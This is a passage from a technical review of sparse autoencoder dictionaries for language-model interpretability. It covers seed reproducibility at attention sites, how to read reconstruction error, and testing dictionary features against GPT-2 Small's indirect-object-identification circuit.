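None of these studies applies its seed, data, random-baseline or knockoff test to the features of an attention dictionary. The closest to a seed test is a significance test by Wang and colleagues, who trained 15 dictionaries per method on the attention output at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared dead features, reconstruction error and delta loss, but did not match features between dictionaries. Anyone with the dictionaries' weights could do that matching without more training.

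It is hard to predict how reproducible attention dictionaries will be. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy lower-rank subspaces, and they mention the collapse of attention outputs as a possible source of such structure. That suggests lower reproducibility at attention sites. But an attention dictionary with many dead features is effectively a small dictionary, and small dictionaries tend to reproduce better.

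Dead features would also distort the comparison unless the researcher removed them first. If the two training runs use different seeds, their dead features keep unrelated directions, so a dictionary that is half dead could match on little more than half its features. If the runs share a seed, dead features that never moved from their initial directions would match perfectly. For dictionaries trained on activations before $W_O$, cosine similarity depends on the partly arbitrary scale of each head, so it would be safer to map the decoder directions through $W_O$ first.

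The missing test leaves some of the attention results described earlier less certain. Kissane and colleagues' experiments on the "board" feature are good evidence about that feature, whether or not another run would find it. But their survey of heads uses a single dictionary per layer, and training with a new seed could change which features score highest for each head. Repeating the survey with several seeds would show how much the estimate of how many heads are polysemantic varies.

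Random transformers might also give different results for attention outputs than for the residual stream. If random queries and keys produce fairly even attention weights, a head's output is close to an average over many earlier tokens and carries little information about any one of them. Single-token features would then be harder to find in attention outputs, and a high explanation score there would be more informative.

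The two sites do differ when the language model itself is retrained. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that the residual stream was consistently more similar across independently trained copies of a model than the attention heads feeding into it. An attention feature that appears with every SAE seed in one model may therefore have no counterpart in the same head of another copy.

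## Reading the reconstruction error

Retraining and random baselines test the features a dictionary has. What the dictionary misses goes into the error term, and the length of that vector is a poor guide to how much it matters. For a small change $\delta$ to an activation, the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the change is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta ,$$

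where the matrix $H$ holds the sensitivity of the predictions to each direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with sensitivities of 4 and 0.04. An error of length 1 along the first coordinate gives a divergence of 2, and an error of the same length along the second gives 0.02. The squared error is 1 in both cases.

### The equal-distance test

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether SAE errors point in sensitive directions. He ran 2 million tokens through GPT-2 Small, using public residual dictionaries with 24,576 features. For each activation $x$ he measured the distance to its reconstruction and drew a random vector at the same distance:

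$$\varepsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2, \qquad x_{\text{rand}} = x + \varepsilon u, \qquad u \text{ a random unit vector.}$$

He replaced the activations at every token position, one layer at a time, first with the reconstructions and then with the random vectors. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer.

Reconstructions from these dictionaries are systematically too short, but their length doesn't explain why they do more damage than the random vector. When Gurnee shortened the activation to the length of its reconstruction and kept its original direction, the predictions barely changed. Errors that compound across token positions don't explain the gap either, because the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random vector when only one position was substituted.

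Individual tokens vary a lot around the average. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, while others did far more. The gap between the damage from the reconstruction and from a typical random vector had almost no correlation with how rare the token was. It correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers, so some tokens have a large gap with every dictionary.

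Gurnee repeated the basic test on attention dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, trained on the head outputs before $W_O$. There the reconstructions raised the KL divergence only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much as the random vectors did, and the change in length accounted for more of the difference. He had expected a smaller gap, since an attention dictionary replaces only one layer's output. This explains the smaller KL divergence at the attention site, but not the smaller ratio, because the random vector at each site has the same length as the error it replaces, so $\varepsilon^2$ cancels in the approximation above. Unless the model responds differently to small and large changes, the ratio depends only on the direction of the errors.

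There is also less evidence for the attention result. A comment under Gurnee's post describes a partial replication on the first two layers of GPT-2 Small and Pythia 70M, which matched the random vectors on cosine similarity instead of distance. For the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, the random vectors did far more damage than the SAE. The commenter thought both results could be right, because that layer is unusually fragile and the random changes were large.

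### Objections to the random baseline

Gurnee suggested that random vectors might be too easy a comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, but the model uses only 500 of them, all equally, and ignores the rest. A random vector puts half its squared length into the ignored dimensions. An SAE error stays within the 500, because the activations do, so it does twice the damage even if nothing is wrong with the dictionary. By the same arithmetic, GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would give a ratio of 2.2 if the model used about 350 of them, and 4.5 if it used about 170.

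Another explanation in the comments would make the result mild evidence for SAEs. Later layers may read an activation by taking its dot product with many particular directions and treating small values as zero. A random error of length 10 in 768 dimensions changes a typical dot product by about 0.36, which might be zeroed out. An error of the same length along one of those directions changes its dot product by 10. If a dictionary contains the right directions but the amounts are slightly wrong, the errors would lie along those directions. Gurnee replied that this predicts consistently extreme damage, whereas many reconstructions were no worse than random errors.

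A third possibility is that the dictionary omits some features. Gurnee's example is token position, which GPT-2 Small encodes in about 20 dimensions. A dictionary would need about 20 active features for position alone, and a sparsity penalty discourages that. Losing a few features entirely could hurt the model's performance more than slightly distorting every feature.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested the first objection by replacing the random baseline. They built on *Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), which predicted that small changes to a real activation should have little effect on a model's output unless they are along the model's features. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this at the last token of ten-token texts, in GPT-2 Small's residual stream before the second block. Moving the activation towards another real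 one changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random one with matched statistics. But both movements subtract the original activation, which is disruptive in itself.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations as the direction:

$$d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert_2} .$$

Depending on the version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are either real activations from elsewhere in the text or random draws with the same mean and covariance as real activations. If activations are a constant plus a sum of features, the constant cancels and $d$ is a mixture of features. In the 1,000-dimension example, $d$ then stays within the 500 dimensions the model uses, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.

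They reproduced Gurnee's gap with ordinary random vectors. Both new baselines generally caused damage much closer to that of the SAE reconstruction, and at layer 6 the damage nearly matched the reconstruction's for dictionaries at several sparsities. The match varied considerably between layers, so the objection explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

This makes the errors ordinary but not harmless. An error that does as much damage as a random mixture of features contains information the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim tested only the residual stream, so the attention ratio of 0.9 to 1.7 still uses the old baseline.

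SAE features also fail to capture some properties of real activations that affect how the model responds to them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that real activations are surrounded by plateaus, where small changes have little effect, and that artificial activations built from SAE features lack these plateaus. Matching the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations made the artificial activations more realistic but did not produce the plateaus.

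### What the error contains

If the error were random noise, nothing about the activation would predict it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it is predictable. They studied the errors of residual dictionaries from Gemma Scope (2B and 9B) and Llama Scope, using about 247,000 activations and leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text. They fitted a matrix $B$ to predict the error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

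$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

On activations not used for fitting, the linear part explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A separate regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length for most dictionaries, with lower values in the first and last few layers.

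Shrinkage, the simplest explanation, does not fully account for the errors that $B$ predicts. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but if $B$ only restored the missing length, its predicted errors would be parallel to $x$. Their cosine similarity with $x$ was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues infer that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

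The cosine of 0.5 also matters for the choice of baseline, because replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ subtracts the error and, with it, some of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim designed their mixtures to avoid subtracting any of $x$. If GPT-2's dictionaries behave like Gemma's, a baseline that also removed part of $x$ would do more damage than the mixtures, and SAE errors would seem less harmful by comparison.

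In the middle layers of both Gemma models, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error at a fixed L0. Suppose a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, split evenly between the two parts. If a wider dictionary lowers the total to 15%, the linear part falls from 10% to 5% and the nonlinear part stays at 10%. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear part contains features the dictionary has not yet learned, and that widening alone would never remove the nonlinear part. At other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat with width.

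To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind, they trained a new dictionary on each part of one dictionary's errors at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The differences were modest: the dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five points lower on automatic interpretability. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so an analyst can't dismiss the nonlinear error as irrelevant noise.

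The study uses attention dictionaries only as predictors. The outputs of the attention, MLP and residual dictionaries at layer 19 each predicted 6% to 10% of the residual dictionary's error at layer 20. Dictionaries at earlier sites can therefore predict some of what a residual dictionary misses, but not most of it. The composition of an attention dictionary's error has not been measured. Running the same regression on that error, $z - \hat{z}$, would take little compute with the public suites.

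Errors can also carry information that later layers depend on. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the residual error terms from a circuit for subject–verb agreement destroys its performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers fully recovers it. The errors may contain intermediate results that the model uses to compute those features. Tests using linear probes to detect logical combinations of simpler features in the errors were inconclusive.

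### Training on the model's output

An SAE trained on squared error has no reason to prefer errors in insensitive directions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, removed squared error at the site from the loss. They splice the SAE in during training, keep the language model's weights frozen, and minimise

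$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the predictions without and with the SAE, and $\phi$ sets the price of activation. A second version adds the squared difference between the original and spliced activations at every later layer. Their main experiments used GPT-2 Small's residual stream before layer 6, counting from zero. Three dictionaries with similar delta loss compare as follows.

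| Training objective | L0 | Live features | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the site | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the standard dictionary's delta loss, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Much of a standard dictionary's capacity therefore goes to details with little effect on the output.

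The version trained only on output reconstructs later activations much worse than the standard dictionary, even though the final predictions are similar. The spliced model may be computing the same answer in a different way, in which case an analyst would be studying a computation that the original model doesn't perform. The features of this version were also not robust across random seeds. The second version was designed to prevent the change in computation, and in later layers its reconstruction errors are extremely close to those of the standard dictionary.

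End-to-end dictionaries should do well on the equal-distance test almost automatically, since training minimises the quantity the test measures. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error directions of these dictionaries, the predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. Two real activations at that site are about 82 apart on average. But changing the dictionaries' features did not affect the output more than changing those of a standard dictionary, and the purely end-to-end features had the least effect. Lee and Heimersheim point out that comparing at equal L0 may be unfair to end-to-end dictionaries. Still, a good score on this test is weak evidence about an end-to-end dictionary's individual features.

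Both papers used residual-stream dictionaries. The method could be harder to use on attention outputs, because deleting one layer's attention output often changes the predictions very little. The KL term then barely penalizes poor reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty could make most of the dictionary's features inactive unless the researcher lowers $\phi$.

### A bound on the original model's loss

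Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a certificate for SAE faithfulness. It is an upper bound on the original model's expected loss on new text, calculated by way of the spliced model. They first run 2.24 million tokens through the SAE and collect every feature that is among the 64 most active on some token. The spliced model may then use only features from this pool $G$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over $N$ evaluation sequences,

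$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h_G) + \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + s_N , \qquad s_N = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\right).$$

$R(M)$ is the expected loss of the original model, and $\hat{R}(h_G)$ is the measured loss of the spliced one. $\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{loss}}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model spliced without the pool restriction. $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of sequences that need a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The last term, $s_N$, allows for sampling error and shrinks as $N$ grows.

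The theorem assumes that the model, the SAE and the pool are all fixed in advance and that the evaluation sequences are independent draws from the same distribution as the new text. It also needs a bounded loss, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, the terms in bits are:

| Term | Bits |
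|---|---|
| Loss of the spliced model | 6.206 |
| Difference in loss | 0.915 |
| Features outside the pool | 0.049 |
| Allowance for sampling | 0.748 |
| Bound | 7.92 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count any bound below 16.97 bits, the score of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, as informative, which is a lenient standard. When splicing raises the loss, the rise enters the bound twice, once in the spliced model's loss and once in the difference. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits, so with unlimited text and a complete pool, a dictionary passes if it raises the loss by less than about 5.8 bits. A rise of 5.8 bits divides the (averaged) probability of the correct token by more than 50.

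| Llama 3 8B layer | Difference in loss (bits) | Same top token as the original | Bound with unlimited text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Layer 20 passes, although the spliced model's top prediction differs from the original's on nearly two thirds of tokens. The measured differences in the table are therefore more useful than the pass mark, but they may overstate the error of these SAEs, which were built to have 192 active features, while the evaluation allows only 64. Errors introduced in early layers grew as they passed through later ones, which partly explains the trend with depth. Depth mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

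A direct bound on the original model is tighter (5.50 bits at the same sample size) and needs no SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say that their certificate covers whether predictions are preserved, not what features mean or what causal role they play. All their dictionaries, including one for Gemma 2B, were on the residual stream. The theorem would also hold for attention outputs, but passing would be even less informative. If deleting an attention output raises the loss by 0.1 bits, a dictionary with no features would add only about 0.2 bits to the bound.

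### Running the equal-distance test at both sites

A comparison that could settle the attention result needs the improved baseline at both sites of the same model:

1. Choose a layer with an attention and a residual dictionary, preferably at several values of L0. Use the same held-out text for both and leave out the token positions that the dictionaries excluded from training.
2. Compute the error at each position. For an attention dictionary trained before $W_O$, pass the error through $W_O$ and any normalisation, so that its length is in the residual stream's coordinates.
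3. Build two substitutes at the same distance from the original: one in a uniformly random direction, and one along the difference between two real activations from that site. Project the attention differences in the same way as the errors before setting their length.
4. Add a control that changes only the activation's length to match the reconstruction's.
5. Run each substitution at one position at a time and then at all positions, with many random draws. Record the KL divergence for each token as well as the average.
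6. Delete the site's output as well, to see how much the predictions depend on it.

If the reconstruction does more damage than uniform noise but about as much as the mixtures, its error behaves like an ordinary combination of things the model represents. The analyst can use the dictionary but should keep the error term in any account of what the model computes. If the reconstruction does more damage than the mixtures, the dictionary is losing something the model particularly depends on. A missing feature is then weak evidence that the model lacks the information, especially on the tokens with the largest gaps.

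If the reconstruction does less damage than the mixtures, its error lies mostly in directions that have little effect on these predictions. This is good evidence that the omissions of a dictionary trained on squared error matter little on this kind of text, but it is the expected result of training an end-to-end dictionary.

A lower ratio at the attention site would mean that attention errors do less damage for their size. It would support using the attention dictionary's reconstructions only if replacing the attention output with them also did much less damage than deleting it.

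## Testing features against a task whose mechanism is known

The toy case with French questions stated the model's variables, so it was easy to tell which dictionary contained them. Researchers almost never know the variables in a real language model. They come closest with one small grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, because they worked out without SAEs how the model does it.

### Indirect object identification

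After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. To solve the task, the model has to detect which name repeats and predict the other one.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small does this. (This is not the Wang who studied effective rank.) Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the right name scores higher than the other on 99.3% of prompts. A third word can still outrank both names, so accuracy can be lower. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own prompts.

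The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before and write this to the residual stream.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) fetch that information and write it into the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction.

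The evidence for these roles comes from interventions. In path patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces a head's output, along chosen routes only, with its output on a prompt that has three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from each head to the prediction and found that the logit difference dropped sharply for three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". In a separate copying test, the name they read was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

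The circuit is an incomplete account of how the model does the task. Two heads make the right answer less likely, and some backup heads copy the name only when a researcher removes the regular name movers. The circuit fails the hardest test that Wang and colleagues set for it. It also leaves out the MLPs, although the model needs those after the first layer to do the task.

A task whose mechanism is known is still the closest thing to ground truth for testing a dictionary. A researcher can write thousands of prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name comes first, and use the known circuit to predict which heads should respond. The researcher can then check any edit made with features by comparing the edited activation with the real activation from the changed prompt.

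### Before or after "and"

The early heads pass on both the repeated name and a "positional signal" that points to its first occurrence. According to Kissane and colleagues, the original analysis showed that this signal was important but not what it encoded. It could have encoded the absolute position of the first "John", for example, or its distance from the second.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer with their GPT-2 Small dictionaries, trained on the joined head outputs. They first checked whether the dictionaries preserve performance on the task by splicing them in one layer at a time. The logit difference stayed about the same for layers 1 to 6 and dropped noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8. For layers 9 to 11 it rose, but the KL divergence was high, so these dictionaries were probably damaging the computation too. They may lack features for the heads that lower the right answer's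 logit.

Scores on ordinary text did not predict which dictionaries would work on this task. The layer 0 dictionary recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text but fails here, while the layer 1 dictionary recovers 78% and passes. The dictionaries also fail in the layers that contain the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so Kissane and colleagues could not follow the whole circuit through features. They suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name, which is hard to learn because each name is rare in the training text. Middle layers can rely on general features such as "this token is a repeat".

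They then ablated the features of layer 5, which contains induction heads, one at a time at the second "John", leaving the error term in place. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated. Ablating the error term had a comparatively minor effect. Path patching each feature into the values of the S-inhibition heads, the route the known circuit predicts, picked out the same three features.

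All three features respond to repeated tokens. Two of them matter when the repeated name first appeared before "and", and the third matters when it first appeared after "and". Layers 3 and 6 have similar features. These findings suggested that the positional signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without SAEs. They altered a prompt, took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted them into the run on the original prompt. In the table, 100% means the logit difference did not change, and 0% means it fell as far as it does when these outputs are set to zero.

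| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, filler text at the start, and filler between the two occurrences | 93% |
| "and" becomes "plus" | 68% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 47% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 44% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 35% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 29% |

The first row is strong evidence against absolute position and distance, since the filler text changes both. It can't distinguish "before *and*" from "first of the two names", because the prompts keep the names in the same order. The other rows address this, because replacing one word does far more damage than the three changes in the first row, even though the names stay in the same order.

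The hypothesis that the signal depends *solely* on "and" is probably too strong. With "plus", the model keeps two thirds of the logit difference, so it may respond to other words that join two names. These prompts also keep their original names, so information about which name repeats may account for some of the remaining difference. Changing the joining word and the names together would show how much that information contributes. But the main conclusion is well supported, and it doesn't depend on the dictionary, which served only to suggest the hypothesis.

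### Using dictionaries from both sites

Kissane and colleagues also traced the signal to name mover head 9.9. Part of this head's query at the last token comes from layer 5's attention output through S-inhibition head 8.6, and its key comes from the residual stream at the name. They decomposed the layer 5 output into features with their attention dictionary, and the residual stream with a public residual dictionary. This splits the attention score into one term for each pair of features, plus error terms.

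Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these tables over 100 prompts, while all the entries involving an error term explained about 15%. The query-side features were for repeated names before or after "and", and included the three from the ablations. The key side had two residual features active on names following "and".

The pairs lower attention to the second name when it is the repeated one and raise attention to it when it is the right answer. S-inhibition heads are named for suppressing the subject, but on these prompts head 8.6 works partly by promoting the answer. This analysis covers only one path through the circuit, but it needed an attention dictionary for the query and a residual dictionary for the key.

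### Building a supervised dictionary

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) set a harder test in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They tested whether a dictionary lets an analyst read and change all the variables in the task. As a benchmark, they built dictionaries directly from three known attributes of the prompts: the indirect object's name (IO), the subject's name (S), and which of the two comes first.

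For an activation $x$ at a given site, the feature for the indirect object being name $n$ is the average activation on such prompts minus the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=n} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{IO}=n] - \mathbb{E}[x] .$$

They calculate the features for the subject and the order in the same way, and reconstruct each activation as the overall mean plus three features:

$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}} .$$

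For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and depends only on the answer and the order. It is $(3, 2)$ when the answer is Mary and comes first, and $(3, 0)$ when Mary comes second. For Anna the values are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. If all four cases are equally common, the overall mean is $(2, 1)$ and the mean for Mary is $(3, 1)$, so the Mary feature is the difference, $(1, 0)$. The Anna feature is $(-1, 0)$, and the feature for "answer first" is $(0, 1)$. Changing Mary to Anna in $(3, 2)$ means subtracting $(1, 0)$ and adding $(-1, 0)$, which gives $(1, 2)$, the correct activation for Anna coming first.

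Simple averages work because the attributes vary independently across the prompts. For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features together by linear regression. If a site doesn't represent an attribute linearly, the features for that attribute shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

The choice of attributes still matters. Describing each prompt by its first, second and third names instead gave a worse approximation of the model's behaviour. However, giving each name a different feature depending on the order of the names produced almost the same reconstructions as the original scheme.

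Makelov and colleagues used different sites from Kissane and colleagues. They built separate dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of individual heads in the circuit, taking the outputs before $W_O$. They had no residual dictionary for this task. In their tests, they changed a whole class of heads at once, such as all the name movers and their backups, to get a stronger effect.

### Approximation, control and interpretation

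Makelov and colleagues first tested whether the reconstructions contain the information the task needs. They replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the normal logit difference remained. They also replaced the activations with the mean plus the error term. If the reconstruction holds all the relevant information, this should do as much damage as using the mean alone. A dictionary could pass the first check and fail the second if its error term also contains that information.

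The second test is sparse control. A supervised dictionary can change Mary to Anna by removing one feature and adding another. For an SAE, Makelov and colleagues took a source prompt with activation $x_s$ and a target prompt with activation $x_t$, identical except for the attribute they wanted to change. They then searched for a set $R$ of features to remove and a set $A$ to add, at most $k$ in total, that bring the source closest to the target:

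$$\min_{R,\,A}\;\Big\lVert\, x_s - \sum_{i \in R} f_i(x_s)\, d_i + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x_t)\, d_i - x_t \Big\rVert_2 , \qquad |R \cup A| \le k .$$

An edit counts as accurate if the model predicts the same next token as it does with the real target activation. This test does not require the dictionary to have exactly the same features as the supervised one.

Accuracy alone would reward the wrong kind of dictionary. With 216 names there are about 93,000 combinations of the three attributes. A dictionary with one feature per combination could reconstruct almost everything with a single active feature, and swapping that feature would always work. But every edit would overwrite the whole activation, so the dictionary would not have separated the attributes at all. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. The share belonging to feature $i$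 is

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{f_i d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2} ,$$

and the shares of all active features add up to 1.

The third test checks the features' labels. Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts on which a feature is active with the prompts that have a property, such as "the indirect object is Mary", and used an F1 score to choose the best match. They then repeated the edits, selecting features by their F1 score for the relevant attribute instead of searching for the best edit. If the labels are causally faithful, removing the features for Mary and adding those for Anna should change the model's answer.

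They ran the tests on two kinds of SAE. Task SAEs learned only from the task's prompts, while general SAEs learned from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The main results were:

| Test | Task SAEs with an L1 penalty | Gated and TopK task SAEs | General SAEs with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Good | Not in the main comparison | Poor |
| Control with two features | Markedly worse than supervised | Competitive with supervised, especially TopK | Worse still; even 32 features sometimes fail |
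| Control using labels | Not much worse than free choice | Competitive, but less so than with free choice | Needs many features for a noticeable effect |

(Gated SAEs use separate parts of the encoder to decide which features are active and how strongly.)

As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, and these did much worse at editing. The control test therefore detects something that training adds in this setting. They also tried a task in which the model completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1712 to the year 17". Swapping two features in the outputs of seven heads gave the right prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without the edit.

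The good result for TopK does not carry over to a downloaded dictionary. The TopK SAEs were trained only on prompts from this task, and those in the main comparison had exactly three active features, the same number as the supervised dictionaries. The general SAEs, which are closer to what an analyst would normally use, failed. But they had the older L1 design and little tuning, and between 20% and 90% of their features were dead. Makelov and colleagues did not test general TopK SAEs on this task, so it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from the training text and how much from the design.

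Accurate feature labels also don't guarantee control over the model's answer. Many features of the general SAEs had F1 scores above 0.8, and their meanings matched the known roles of the heads. Name mover outputs had features for the name they copy, and induction heads had features for the order of the names. Yet changing the answer through these SAEs required editing many features. A feature can be active on exactly the right prompts and still carry only part of the information that later heads use.

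### Missing and divided variables

One of two failures that appeared even in SAEs trained on the task is occlusion, where a larger variable hides a smaller one. The query of name mover 10.0 contains both names, because name movers in layer 9 have already written the answer to the residual stream. Removing either name from the query changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so both matter. In a wide sweep of training settings, the best dictionaries had a matching feature for 85% of the indirect-object names but only 10% of the subject names.

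The supervised features for the indirect object are slightly longer on average, and Makelov and colleagues tested whether this was the cause. They shrank those features in the activations and retrained the SAEs, which then found fewer indirect-object names and more subject names. Synthetic data with two sets of random features of unequal length gave a similar result, though the effect was weaker under a looser matching rule.

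Occlusion is a particular concern for residual dictionaries because the layer outputs summed in a residual vector can differ in size far more than the two sets of names do here. Small variables are probably harder to find in the residual stream than in the output of the layer that produced them, though no one has tested this on the indirect-object task.

The other failure is over-splitting. Which name comes first is a binary variable, but in the same queries the SAEs divided it among ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with no evident common meaning. The split features were more similar across random seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

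A toy model suggests why training favours this. Makelov and colleagues drew points in 100 dimensions from two clusters, centred on opposite sides of the origin at distance 2. The natural description has two features, one per cluster. But the squared distance from the origin to each centre is 4, while the squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre averages 100, so most of the reconstruction error comes from the spread within clusters. An SAE with 1,000 randomly placed features can capture some of that spread, and it had a lower total loss than the two-feature SAE across the range of L1 penalties tested. The two-feature solution has a higher loss even with unlimited data, so more training data would not help.

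### How both studies can be right

Kissane and colleagues used features to explain part of the circuit, and Makelov and colleagues found that general SAEs give poor control over it. These results are compatible because finding a causally relevant feature is much easier than recovering a complete set of variables.

Suppose a dictionary spreads the order of the names over ten features, all active together, and each adds 0.3 to the logit difference. Ablating any one of them lowers the difference by 0.3, above the 0.2 threshold in the layer 5 experiment. That feature's strongest examples could then point an analyst to the right variable. But replacing the feature with its counterpart for the other order would leave nine tenths of the signal unchanged, so the edit would fail. An analyst could use such a dictionary to discover the role of "and" but couldn't control it with one feature.

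Order is also easier to capture than names, because it takes only two values and is relevant to every prompt, while a particular name is rare in ordinary text. Kissane and colleagues succeeded with order, but their SAEs failed in the late layers, where they suspect names matter most. Makelov and colleagues also found order features in the induction heads, using SAEs trained on general text.

Results on approximation differ. Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries preserve the task at layers 5 and 6, while Makelov and colleagues report that their general SAEs do badly on this test. This may be because Kissane and colleagues reconstruct all of a layer's head outputs together, while Makelov and colleagues reconstruct each head separately. The many dead features in Makelov and colleagues' SAEs may also have contributed. Running both sets of dictionaries on the same prompts would show which explanation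 is right.

A supervised dictionary can show that a variable is present and editable, but the researcher has to supply the description of that variable. In every prompt Makelov and colleagues used, "and" joins the two names, so the first name is always the one before "and". Their order feature would work equally well whether the model tracks the order of the names or the word "and". In this case the unsupervised dictionary led to a more precise description.

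One could compare the studies directly by replacing the layer 5 features for "before *and*" with the one for "after *and*" and checking whether the name movers switch to the wrong name. This would apply the control test to the features that Kissane and colleagues found by ablation.

### Later tests and the missing comparison of sites

Makelov and colleagues test the residual stream only once, on a different task and a different model, which has four layers and 33 million parameters. In a short story, a child loves an animal and a sport, and the text ends "really loved both", so either could come next. Using a supervised feature to change the animal in the residual stream after the last layer made the new animal the highest-scoring of six in 73% of cases. Inserting the real activation from a story with that animal did so in 77%.

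Residual-stream TopK dictionaries trained on the model's own training text explained the variance well, but swapping two to eight of their features had less effect than the supervised edit. This result can't be compared with the good TopK results on attention heads, because the head dictionaries had only three active features per token. The residual dictionaries had 32 or 64, so swapping eight changes a small part of the total.

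*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark with four tasks, including indirect object identification. In one of its two tracks, each method converts an activation into new coordinates and selects the ones that are meant to hold a given variable. The benchmark then sets those coordinates to their values from another prompt and checks whether the model's output changes as it should if they hold that variable. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples. SAE features did no better than neurons, the activation's ordinary coordinates.

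A supervised method has an advantage when the benchmark tests the variable it learned from. The tie between SAEs and neurons counts more against SAEs, because using neurons requires no dictionary. The tie fits better with the poor results for general SAEs on the indirect-object task than with the good results for TopK SAEs trained on that task.

The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which used the same benchmark, report substantial improvements from methods with non-linear functions. Some variables may therefore not correspond to single directions, which would limit any dictionary that reconstructs activations as a sum of directions. But a flexible function can also combine scattered information into a variable that the model never computes, so better scores don't establish that the model represents its variables non-linearly.

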